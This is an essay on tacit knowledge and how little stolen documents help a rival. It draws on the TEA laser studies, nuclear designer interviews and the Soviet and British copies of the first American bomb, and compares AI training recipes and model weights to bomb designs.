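# Tacit knowledge and the limits of document theft in nuclear weapons and AI

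## What tacit knowledge is and what a thief can take

Tacit knowledge is unwritten skill and judgement that people learn by practice or by working beside someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words, drawings, equations or code. The distinction comes from the philosophy of science. Since the 1990s historians and sociologists have used it to argue that stolen designs help a nuclear weapons programme less than one would expect. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question, because an AI developer has two kinds of secret that a rival might want: its methods for training a model, and the trained model itself, which is a set of computer files.

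In both fields, documents can leave something out for several quite different reasons, and what a thief still lacks depends on the reason.

The standard nuclear study, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, argued that knowledge held in people is crucial to developing the bomb. The book-chapter version, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, defines explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be stored, copied and passed on by impersonal means, such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully formulated in this way "and perhaps cannot". Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, hardly anyone can say how, and parents teach children by showing them and letting them fall off. The "perhaps" in the definition matters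 because a better set of papers might contain knowledge that nobody has written down yet, but not knowledge that nobody can write down.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis describes its political origins in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Polanyi believed that Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia had attacked the freedom of science, and he feared that British admirers of J. D. Bernal, who wanted the state to plan research, would do the same at home. If research depends on knowledge so personal that no state can possess it, no state can sensibly manage research. The argument about stolen bomb designs applies the same reasoning to a foreign state that has the papers.

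### Who managed to build a TEA laser

Some of the clearest evidence that documents can fall short comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure and is far simpler than a bomb. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret for two years before announcing it. In 1970 Harry Collins, then a sociology student, looked for scientists who were trying to build something new and found a group working on the laser. He traced the technique to seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser in the summer of 1971, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which it had come (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*).

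Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one running. Of the twelve transfers of information he traced, four involved people moving for a long stay. Respondents twice described trying to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Money and secrecy explain little of this. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. The Canadians published papers and received visitors from all over the world.

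The missing knowledge could be a very small detail. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a laser whose circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a large capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the wire is. People who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) was then too high for the laser to work. People who had visited another laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too.

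Experts also passed on worries that turned out to be needless. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and others said they answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing.

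Collins studied only one device in a dozen laboratories, and he said he had picked a field unusually suited to his argument, one so new that physicists had not learned its skills during their training. He also did not claim that documents could never be enough. By the time he published, one journal article had appeared with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university had started to build the device from that article, though its staff began by telephoning the authors.

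### Which kinds could someone write down?

A concealed trick, an overlooked wire and a steady hand are obviously different things, and Collins later said that his early work had run them together. He first pulled them apart in a study of physicists who were trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists when they meet:

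- things that the expert hides, or that a journal has no room for;
- things that the expert does not think to mention, because the two parties have their eye on different variables;
- things that one has to point at, demonstrate or feel;
- things that the expert does without realising that they matter;
- things that people do with no idea how, such as speaking their own language grammatically.

Collins's later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reduces the list to three. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers, restates them.

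*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or does not know what the other person needs to hear. People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans classify the skill of building and handling experimental equipment as somatic. Collins thinks that science could in principle describe this kind of knowledge explicitly. The description would be of little help to a thief, since even a complete account of balance would not keep a beginner upright.

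*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share a practice, and it includes their sense of what counts as doing it properly. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Nobody can write this kind of knowledge down "as far as we can foresee", though Collins leaves open that some genius may one day explain it.

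The three kinds usually occur together, and they feel the same to the learner, who acquires each by spending time with someone who has it. They differ, however, in how easily they can be stolen. Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which is the kind a spy has most to gain from. The length of a wire, for example, fits into one sentence, and a thief with a fuller set of papers or an insider who will answer questions might well get it. This weakens any claim that stolen documents are useless as such, but does not refute it, because the laboratories with working lasers did not themselves understand everything that made them work, and nobody records a detail they think is irrelevant. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gives it, because this is where the line between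 tacit and explicit is least clear.

### Black-boxing

The tacit share of a technique tends to shrink as the technique ages. Dennis's first example is the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that E. O. Lawrence developed at Berkeley in the 1930s. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but builders elsewhere often could not make one work without one of his students. When Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the day, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Today a company can buy a particle accelerator for industrial work.

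The second example is PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, which biologists use to copy DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Then manufacturers standardised the process and sold it as a machine. A new user now needs training only on that machine, which is much easier to learn.

Black-boxing means building a former skill into a machine, program or product that others can buy and use without having the skill. The manufacturer now holds the skill instead. Collins describes black-boxing as one of four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. In two of the others, people put the missing knowledge into words, either because contact brings it to light or because the science improves. In the fourth, the knowledge stays tacit and spreads from person to person. Knowledge of how to make the sapphire measurement spread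 this way for a time. A Moscow group had reported its results about twenty years before anyone in the West could match them, and a Glasgow team did so in 1999 only after exchanging visits with the Russians. A member of that team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Within a few years, a laboratory could use a TEA laser without knowing how to build one. By the time Collins published, two Canadian firms were manufacturing the laser and had sold one to a British laboratory that had tried and failed to build its own.

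All this is reason not to assume that the difficulties of the 1940s apply unchanged today. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this objection and replied, mainly on the evidence of Iraq, that off-the-shelf equipment reduces the need for skill in a bomb programme but does not remove it. The pace of change may also differ between fields. The *Nature* editorial *The trouble with replication* cites security analysts who think nuclear know-how is eroding for lack of testing, and British researchers who see biology moving in the opposite direction.

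### Two predictions about copied weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Suppose all design work stopped for two generations and the last designers died. If tacit knowledge matters as much as MacKenzie and Spinardi think, later builders would have to reinvent the bomb even though the drawings survived.

Nobody can run that test. The spread of the bomb from one country to another comes fairly close to it, though, because most programmes had little contact with people who had built one before. From the nature of tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi drew two predictions:

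1. *Re-creation is costly.* Newcomers can copy explicit knowledge, but they have to create tacit knowledge afresh, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier the second time. A later programme should therefore need time and staff on something like the original scale, even if it has the documents.
2. *Copies come out different.* No complete set of instructions exists, so people who set out to copy may end up with a different skill and a different product.

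They tested these against the histories of national programmes, including the Soviet one, which began from a stolen American design, and interviewed nearly fifty people from the weapons laboratories. They call the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

The first prediction is hard to test because the length of a bomb programme includes the time it takes to produce fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), and a country may have to build a whole industry to do that. A slow programme is evidence of missing skill only if we can separate the delay it causes from the time needed to produce the material. Dennis also points out that latecomers have an advantage over the pioneers because they already know that a bomb is possible. Such knowledge can help more than one might expect. For example, a physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so much patience to start that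 nobody would believe in it without already knowing that it worked.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a country can bring in relevant skill from civil nuclear power or ordinary military engineering. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) found that successful programmes almost always relied on their own nationals rather than recruits from abroad, but that many of the first generation had trained in foreign nuclear laboratories, often under cover of an energy programme. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. So a programme without foreign bomb-builders may still have a fair amount of the tacit knowledge it needs.

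A difference between a copy and the original supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's second prediction when the builders wanted an exact copy but could not make one. Differences also arise because any two hand-built objects vary somewhat, and because engineers sometimes change a design when they prefer their own.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

People who say that tacit knowledge limits the value of stolen designs may mean that documents are useless without people who have done the work (the strong thesis), or that a programme without such people will go more slowly (the weak thesis).

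Dennis holds the weak version. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop an illicit programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error and take longer to finish. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay matters to him because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

The nuclear record does not suggest the strong thesis, though the laser study by itself might, since nobody in it built a working laser using only written sources. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, and accept this as evidence against a strongly "local" view of the knowledge involved. They add that nobody can rule out simpler routes to a crude but workable weapon.

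The weak thesis is much safer, partly because it is such a modest claim. One programme that succeeded from documents alone would refute the strong thesis, but almost no outcome would refute the weak one unless somebody specifies how long the delay should be and compared with what. Dennis gives no figure. Delays of six months and ten years both count as "slower", but a government would respond to them very differently. It also matters whether the comparison is with a programme that has skilled advisers or one that has no documents, because documents may save much time and still leave much to learn.

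### Recipes, weights and inference

Asking the same question about AI requires three terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training gradually adjusts those numbers, using a great deal of data, until the program does its task well. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*, which the developer stores as files. The *training recipe* is the set of methods, settings, data choices and ordered steps the developer used to produce them. RAND, an American research organisation, uses "algorithmic insight" to mean a single technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, and a recipe contains many of these. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce output. It requires the weights, code that can read them and suitable computers.

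A training recipe is like the design documents of a bomb. It describes how to make the model, but it may omit things its writers did not think to record. Model weights are like the finished bomb, because the skilled work of making them is already done.

| What a thief takes | Nuclear weapons | AI | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Design drawings and reports | Training recipe | Unwritten skill, plus fissile material for a bomb, or data and computing power for a model |
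| Finished article | A complete weapon | Model weights | For a second weapon, everything in the row above; for a model, running code and hardware |
| Skilled person | Designer, engineer or machinist | Researcher or engineer | Materials or computers, and the skills of the colleagues who stayed behind |

The parallel fails in the second row. Stealing a bomb gives the thief one bomb and leaves the owner with one fewer, whereas someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies at almost no cost. MacKenzie and Spinardi observed that it is "much easier to copy a book or a computer program than to write it", and they meant this as a contrast with tacit skill. Weights do not fit neatly on either side of that contrast. They are symbols in a file that can be stored and copied without their author, so they meet the test for explicit knowledge. But the network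 acquired its abilities from examples, and nobody, including the developer, has spelled those abilities out. MacKenzie and Spinardi also called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Training on examples is a way around that barrier, and it produces a file that can be copied.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, but to train its successor they would also need the training method and the tacit knowledge that a written account of it leaves out. The British laboratory that gave up on building its TEA laser and bought one from Canada was in much the same position, since it could use the laser but not build another. The difference is that weights can be copied, whereas the laboratory would have had to buy a second laser.

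## What nuclear weapons designers say about unwritten skill

The value of a stolen bomb design depends partly on how much of designers' knowledge is never written down. Later writers on this question still rely on the interviews in *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi conducted them between April 1989 and December 1991, mostly with staff of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and Livermore, a rival U.S. laboratory founded in California in 1952. They interviewed computing specialists and designers, including Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, as well as two retired members of the British weapons establishment at Aldermaston. Because MacKenzie and Spinardi had no security clearances, they asked about how designers work rather than about the features of any weapon.

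The interviewers started with well-known laboratory members and followed up further names from there, which skewed the sample towards senior people. They could not ask everyone the same questions. Interviewees could correct or withdraw their quotations, and three withdrew some.

### Judgement and computer codes

By the late 1980s, designers used large computer programs, which they called codes, to predict how a weapon would behave. A typical code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and most of the theory in it was settled physics. Two designers described the codes as incomplete, even though this is where one would most expect explicit knowledge to replace a designer. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them". The other said that the codes covered 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half.

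The laboratories used nuclear tests to compensate for the shortcomings of their codes. They adjusted each code until it reproduced the results of past tests, and only then used it for new designs. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield (the energy of the explosion) came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes nobody could explain why a yield fell well short of the prediction, or why a code gave the right answer. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests were experiments to check the physics rather than trials of a weapon. Even these left many questions open, because a test gives only the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, and several different models may fit that result.

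Designers filled the remaining gap with what they call judgement, a feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much temperature, a weapon's age or a production quirk will matter. One Livermore designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic."

The failed textbook is striking evidence because its author had access to the secrets and was writing for colleagues who wanted to learn. But his brief explanation could mean either that nobody can put this knowledge into words or that it changes faster than anyone can write it down. In the second case, a thief could get a good deal of it by stealing the latest notes.

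Newcomers learned by working beside experienced designers. Even someone with a background in the right physics took five years to become useful, and full training could take ten. Two Los Alamos designers estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another interviewee put the number at about seventy. Younger designers took their computer results to colleagues who had been through tests, and no design went into production without intensive review. One designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test, and that he had seen men cry over how colleagues received their proposals.

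These figures are uncertain because each is the estimate of one or two people. The textbook, the ten years of training and the 95 per cent all come from an interview with one man, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote from notes rather than a recording. Their general finding, that there was "a degree of consensus" that explicit knowledge alone was not enough, is more reliable than any of the numbers.

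### Making the parts

Turning a design into an object also takes skill. Calculations use perfect spheres and cylinders, but one interviewee said that "nothing is truly a sphere", and how close a part comes depends on the machinist. Computer-controlled tools reduce this dependence but do not end it. Inspectors could not check some joints without destroying them, and the laboratories found no instrument that could inspect one kind of surface as well as the human eye.

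The factories had the full drawings and specifications but still had to keep asking the designers for help. Parts got nicked and scratched during assembly, and when factory staff could not tell whether the damage mattered, they sent reports to the laboratories. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

Three members of Livermore's staff wrote in a 1987 report to Congress, which MacKenzie and Spinardi quote at length, that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication." They said that no specification could cover everything and that factory workers learn to fill the gaps. The problem returns whenever a factory makes the "same" weapon again years later, because by then suppliers have closed, safety rules forbid some of the old materials, and different people are doing the work. The United States later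 had this problem with Fogbank, a warhead material it struggled to make a second time.

### Reasons to discount the testimony

Designers had a motive for saying all this. Many of them opposed a treaty banning nuclear tests, and if their judgement depends on testing, such a treaty would destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem themselves, and add that an elite whose jobs are at risk may want to justify itself. They single out the 1987 report to Congress, which contains the plainest statement that documents are not enough, as part of the struggle against a test ban.

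They reply that people with other motives agreed. The minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The computing specialists might have gained by claiming that their codes were sufficient, but none did, and some gave good reasons why the codes were not. This agreement makes it unlikely that the claim was only lobbying, but it could still reflect a shared professional belief, since everyone involved had worked in the same few institutions.

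A more serious problem is that all but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons. The armed forces wanted small, light warheads that used little scarce material, which pushed designs "near the cliff", where a slight change in conditions can make a weapon fail. Everyone agrees that designing such weapons takes experienced judgement, but one interviewee said that much of the physics in larger, simpler weapons is "quite forgiving".

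Gusterson's fieldwork supports the same conclusion. In *Designed for death*, an interview with Helen Caldicott, he recalled that laboratory life before 1992 revolved around designing and testing new weapons. He said the designers really lived for adjusting old designs to get more explosive power out of something smaller and lighter. He had unusually good access to them. He told Caldicott that he shared houses with laboratory staff for two years, went to a different church each Sunday and joined the basketball and baseball teams.

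Test counts also suggest that refining a weapon is harder than building a first one. Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, reports an average of six test explosions per new American model and up to 22 for a French one. The overseas programmes, by contrast, seem to have succeeded with their first test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the interviews may not apply to simpler weapons, which is one reason they turned to the history of other countries' programmes. However, they also report that designers had more confidence in explicit knowledge for the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb than for the fission bomb that sets it off. This supports their case for a first bomb, because a new nuclear state has to build the fission bomb first.

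### Have the laboratories begun to forget?

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 1992, so its laboratories now provide some evidence on whether unwritten skill dies out. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a country might "uninvent" the bomb by accident, keeping its weapons while the people who understood them retired. They had a small precedent in the three-year voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust the computer codes more. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one interviewee said. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service.

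In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired members to discuss its future, and they feared a repetition. One predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

The work changed after testing ended. Gusterson (2005) calls the period without tests "virtual", following "charismatic" and "routine" periods in the laboratories' history. In the virtual period, scientists try to learn about ageing weapons from laser fusion experiments. They also convert old two-dimensional codes into three-dimensional ones for new supercomputers, and use present-day physics to interpret test records filed away since the 1950s and 1960s. In this last task they are somewhat like a document thief, because they often cannot consult the people who wrote the records, but they do have colleagues nearby who know similar weapons well.

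Benjamin Sims, writing at Los Alamos in 2007, thought the interviews had given too much weight to the designers. He described weapons skill as spread across many specialties, and getting the specialists to work together as a tacit skill in itself. He called this kind of knowledge transactional. He argued that the laboratory's knowledge changed when testing ended, but did not vanish. If he is right, counting veteran designers is a poor way to measure what a laboratory can still do. A foreign programme would also gain less from hiring one of them, because he would bring only his own share of the skill and not the working relationships around it. But the laboratories' interests had also changed by then. In the 1980s they had reason to say that judgement could not survive without tests. By 2007, their job was to vouch for weapons without them.

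Buffett was more pessimistic. She pointed out that weapons designed to last ten years were already more than twenty years old, and that the last people with testing experience were about to retire. She judged that neither the working environment at Livermore nor its data management helped to pass on unwritten skill. Buffett was an Air Force officer and nurse writing a research paper at the Air War College. She relied largely on the interviews already described for her view of whether design needs tacit knowledge, so her paper should not count as a second, independent source on that question.

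MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their original claim, writing that the weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, qualifies it further. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. Losing tacit knowledge is only one of the ways this system can break down. He borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which production stops but everything needed to restart it remains, and strong decline, in which the materials are gone and the skilled people have left or died. Recovery from strong decline is possible but very hard.

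Ritchie thinks the American nuclear weapons complex declined from the 1990s, as senior officials lost interest and nuclear careers became less attractive, until the government intervened. He does not think any country can disarm in an absolutely irreversible way, because a disarmed state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. On this view, uninvention makes the bomb slower and more expensive to rebuild, though how much slower remains an open question.

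### From the designer to the thief

The interviews do not show how long a thief would be delayed, and the ten years of training are not an estimate of that delay. Nobody at Los Alamos in 1943 had designed a nuclear weapon, yet the laboratory had working bombs by the summer of 1945. It made up for its inexperience with a large staff. The first plan for the laboratory, from autumn 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory had also taken on the purification of plutonium. The experts of 1942 had greatly underestimated the practical work, so experts on this subject can underestimate the difficulty as well as overestimate it.

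The evidence about production is probably more relevant to theft than the evidence about judgement. Someone who steals a proven design does not need to judge whether it will work, because its owners have already tested it. The thief still has to manufacture it, and the American factories could not do that from the documents alone. Unlike a thief, they could ask the designer questions. A foreign programme would also have to replace many of the original materials and suppliers, and decide which substitutes were harmless. An old, heavy design would tolerate more mistakes than a modern warhead, but the interviews do not show how many more.

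Designers disagree about how hard it would be to make a crude weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, who had designed bombs at Los Alamos, argued that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a workable one with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Teller called it a myth that someone could secretly build a nuclear explosive in a garage. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis. He and his colleagues still thought that a terrorist group with fissile material could succeed, but said it would need people with thorough knowledge of several separate fields. They also said that the necessary operations, though described in print, would be very unlikely to go smoothly for anyone who had not done them before. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later account, but they knew of nobody who had tried to build a bomb in this way.

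## Soviet and British attempts to copy the first American bomb

The Soviet Union and Britain both began their nuclear weapons programmes by trying to copy the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and dropped on Nagasaki the following month. Both relied on Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who went to Los Alamos with a British mission and worked closely on the bomb's design. Dennis notes that Britain had access to Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only the documents he passed to its agents. If skilled people matter more than their documents, Britain should have found the copying easier.

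### The Soviet copy

Fuchs's papers went to people who could understand them. Leningrad physicists had published work on nuclear chain reactions before the German invasion of 1941, and in September 1942 Stalin approved a small research project, which Igor Kurchatov soon led. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet programme, estimates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer, worked on the project in early 1945. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme.

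In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the weapon, studied Fuchs's material with a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy one that had worked. Khariton later told Holloway that they were also under pressure to be quick. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and nobody from it joined the Soviet project.

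MacKenzie and Spinardi quote Khariton as saying that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the amount of experimental work, because Soviet scientists and engineers still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

But the Soviet scientists repeated everything out of distrust, not for lack of skill. Khariton's team checked everything because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. That doubt would have forced them to redo the work even if the description was complete. Earlier, in October 1941, a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow, but nobody acted on it, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Beria thought the spies' information might be a trap.

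Secrecy further reduced the value of the papers, because Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that the intelligence existed. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) recounts that he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. Some of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

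Engineering caused more trouble than nuclear physics. Even with the stolen material, chemical engineers needed considerable effort to make explosive parts of consistent quality, and the electrical system that set them off was also difficult. The scientists had little experience of mass production. In 1948 the weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy, and a second senior engineer took over the electrical system. Khariton was asked why he needed so many people when he first named 70 he wanted for the laboratory, but he eventually needed many times that number.

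The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Its builders thought it was very close to the American original, with minor differences. These differences only weakly support MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that copies will differ from the original. Holloway thinks the bomb was probably not an exact copy because an exact copy would have cost more to make. If so, the builders may have departed from the original to save money, even where they could have matched it.

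### The British copy

Britain had a much closer connection with the American bomb. Refugee physicists working in Britain had shown in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and more than twenty British scientists later worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles. The United States ended the collaboration with its Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The British had left their written records behind under their agreement with the Americans, so the veterans helped compile a working manual from memory. They hoped it would allow Britain to duplicate the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work".

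Fuchs was especially useful to the British. His work for Soviet intelligence had given him an outstanding memory of what Los Alamos had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken written material away.

The veterans could list the bomb's components clearly and explain its principle, but their practical knowledge had large gaps. They had worked in many of the laboratory's divisions, though not all, and knowing what a finished part should be like did not mean they knew how to make it. Their knowledge of how to work plutonium metal was "sketchy". The British often had to invent techniques for assembling the electrical system, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they could perform them reliably. Even in areas where the British felt confident, they ran into practical problems they could not entirely solve.

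Britain's first plan for a post-war atomic research establishment, from November 1944, called for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone. The last year was a "frantic race against time", and the team solved serious problems only at the last moment.

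A lack of skill explains only part of this work. The British also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in files at Los Alamos. A thief with those files could have skipped the repeat experiments. The Soviet team had Fuchs's papers, so in this respect it may have been better equipped than some of his former colleagues.

The British bomb differed from the original much more than the Soviet one did. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon, so they wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. They then began to worry that assembling it in flight might accidentally start a nuclear reaction. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly changed the design of the core, and the team changed it again in 1951. The final version was more complicated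 and less tolerant of imperfect parts, and the team was not confident it would work until the summer of 1952, after trials without a nuclear explosion.

The British changed the core because they had stricter safety requirements, not because they had forgotten how to make the old one. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the change as a failure to duplicate the American bomb, and the British certainly wanted what they called the "safe feeling" of making something that had already worked. But their trouble manufacturing parts whose purpose they fully understood is better evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument.

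Britain had veterans of Los Alamos but took about five years to copy the bomb, while the Soviet Union took four. Britain's slower pace is poor evidence that veterans are of little use, because the two governments treated their programmes so differently. Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. In Britain, government organisations with other priorities resisted releasing skilled staff, and there was less money for producing plutonium. The British case does show that twenty or so people could not bring home everything a laboratory as large as Los Alamos had learned.

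### How long each programme took

MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for every country they believed had developed nuclear weapons. The dates for the first five countries are the best documented.

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier successful team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
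| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it | 1967 |

No later programme was faster than the first. On the face of it, this is what one would expect if each country had to acquire the skill afresh. But these totals include the time each country spent making its own fissile material. (Livermore, whose first tests failed, could draw on the national stock.)

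In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 its nuclear programme involved over 600,000 people, of whom about 500,000 were mining, prospecting or building. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that produced plutonium and enriched uranium. The first experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after its American equivalent, and the reactor that produced plutonium for weapons did not start until June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb fourteen months later.

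Khariton's team could not have tested a plutonium bomb before it had the plutonium, so any lack of skill in designing and assembling the weapon can account for only about a year of the Soviet programme's length. A lack of tacit knowledge may still have delayed the programme by more than that, because reactors and chemical plants also take skill to build and run. Holloway mentions serious problems with plutonium production and says that the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But delays in production are not evidence that bomb designers have special unwritten judgement.

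The starting dates are also partly a matter of convention. The table counts the Soviet programme from 1945, although Kurchatov had been directing research since the winter of 1942–43, and the British one from 1947, although British scientists had been studying the problem since 1940. Counting from the earlier dates would make both countries look much slower. The American figure covers the whole effort from 1942, but Los Alamos had existed for only a little over two years before its first test.

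Countries also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and how much they could spend. The United States was at war and believed it was racing Germany. In France, a weapons programme faced significant political opposition, and many people there thought it too ambitious for any country but a superpower. China was much poorer than the others and trained tens of thousands of peasants to look for and refine uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept these objections, which rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon".

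Staff numbers are more informative because some of them exclude people who produced the fissile material. France had more than 750 people working on the bomb in 1957, not counting plutonium production, and three times as many two years later. Britain had more than 1,000. These are large teams for a task whose basic principle was already public. However, France may have employed more people than a first bomb required, since two members of its programme said they wanted to measure how nuclear explosions behave as well as cause one.

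China's experience also shows that having experts present does not guarantee that they will teach. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but never delivered it, and it apparently never gave China design information as detailed as what Fuchs had given Moscow. It helped far more with the nuclear industry, supplying a reactor and training thousands of engineers. The Chinese called the visiting Soviet weapons designers "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, two of these designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and found useful. The Chinese may have learned more from these papers than from the designers themselves. Even so, they developed their own design and began with uranium, whereas the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all begun with plutonium. China's main difficulties, as elsewhere,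 were in practical engineering.

### How much time did spying save?

Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, so by this estimate spying saved roughly two to three years. Holloway bases the estimate on the strength of Soviet physics. By 1941 Soviet researchers had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, and they later developed hydrogen bombs independently. He adds that they could use the intelligence well only because they were already so advanced. In the 2018 interview he said only that they could have built the bomb without it, but more slowly.

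The participants' statements seem to conflict. Kurchatov wrote during the project that intelligence had allowed the Soviet team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work, while Khariton said that it had hardly reduced the experimental work. Kurchatov was probably referring to guidelines for research, which can save a laboratory from pursuing a method that fails, and Khariton to the work his team had to do once it had chosen the method. Kurchatov also had reason to emphasize the value of the intelligence, since he was writing to one of the officials to whom he answered. Khariton had reason to play it down because he was defending his colleagues' reputation.

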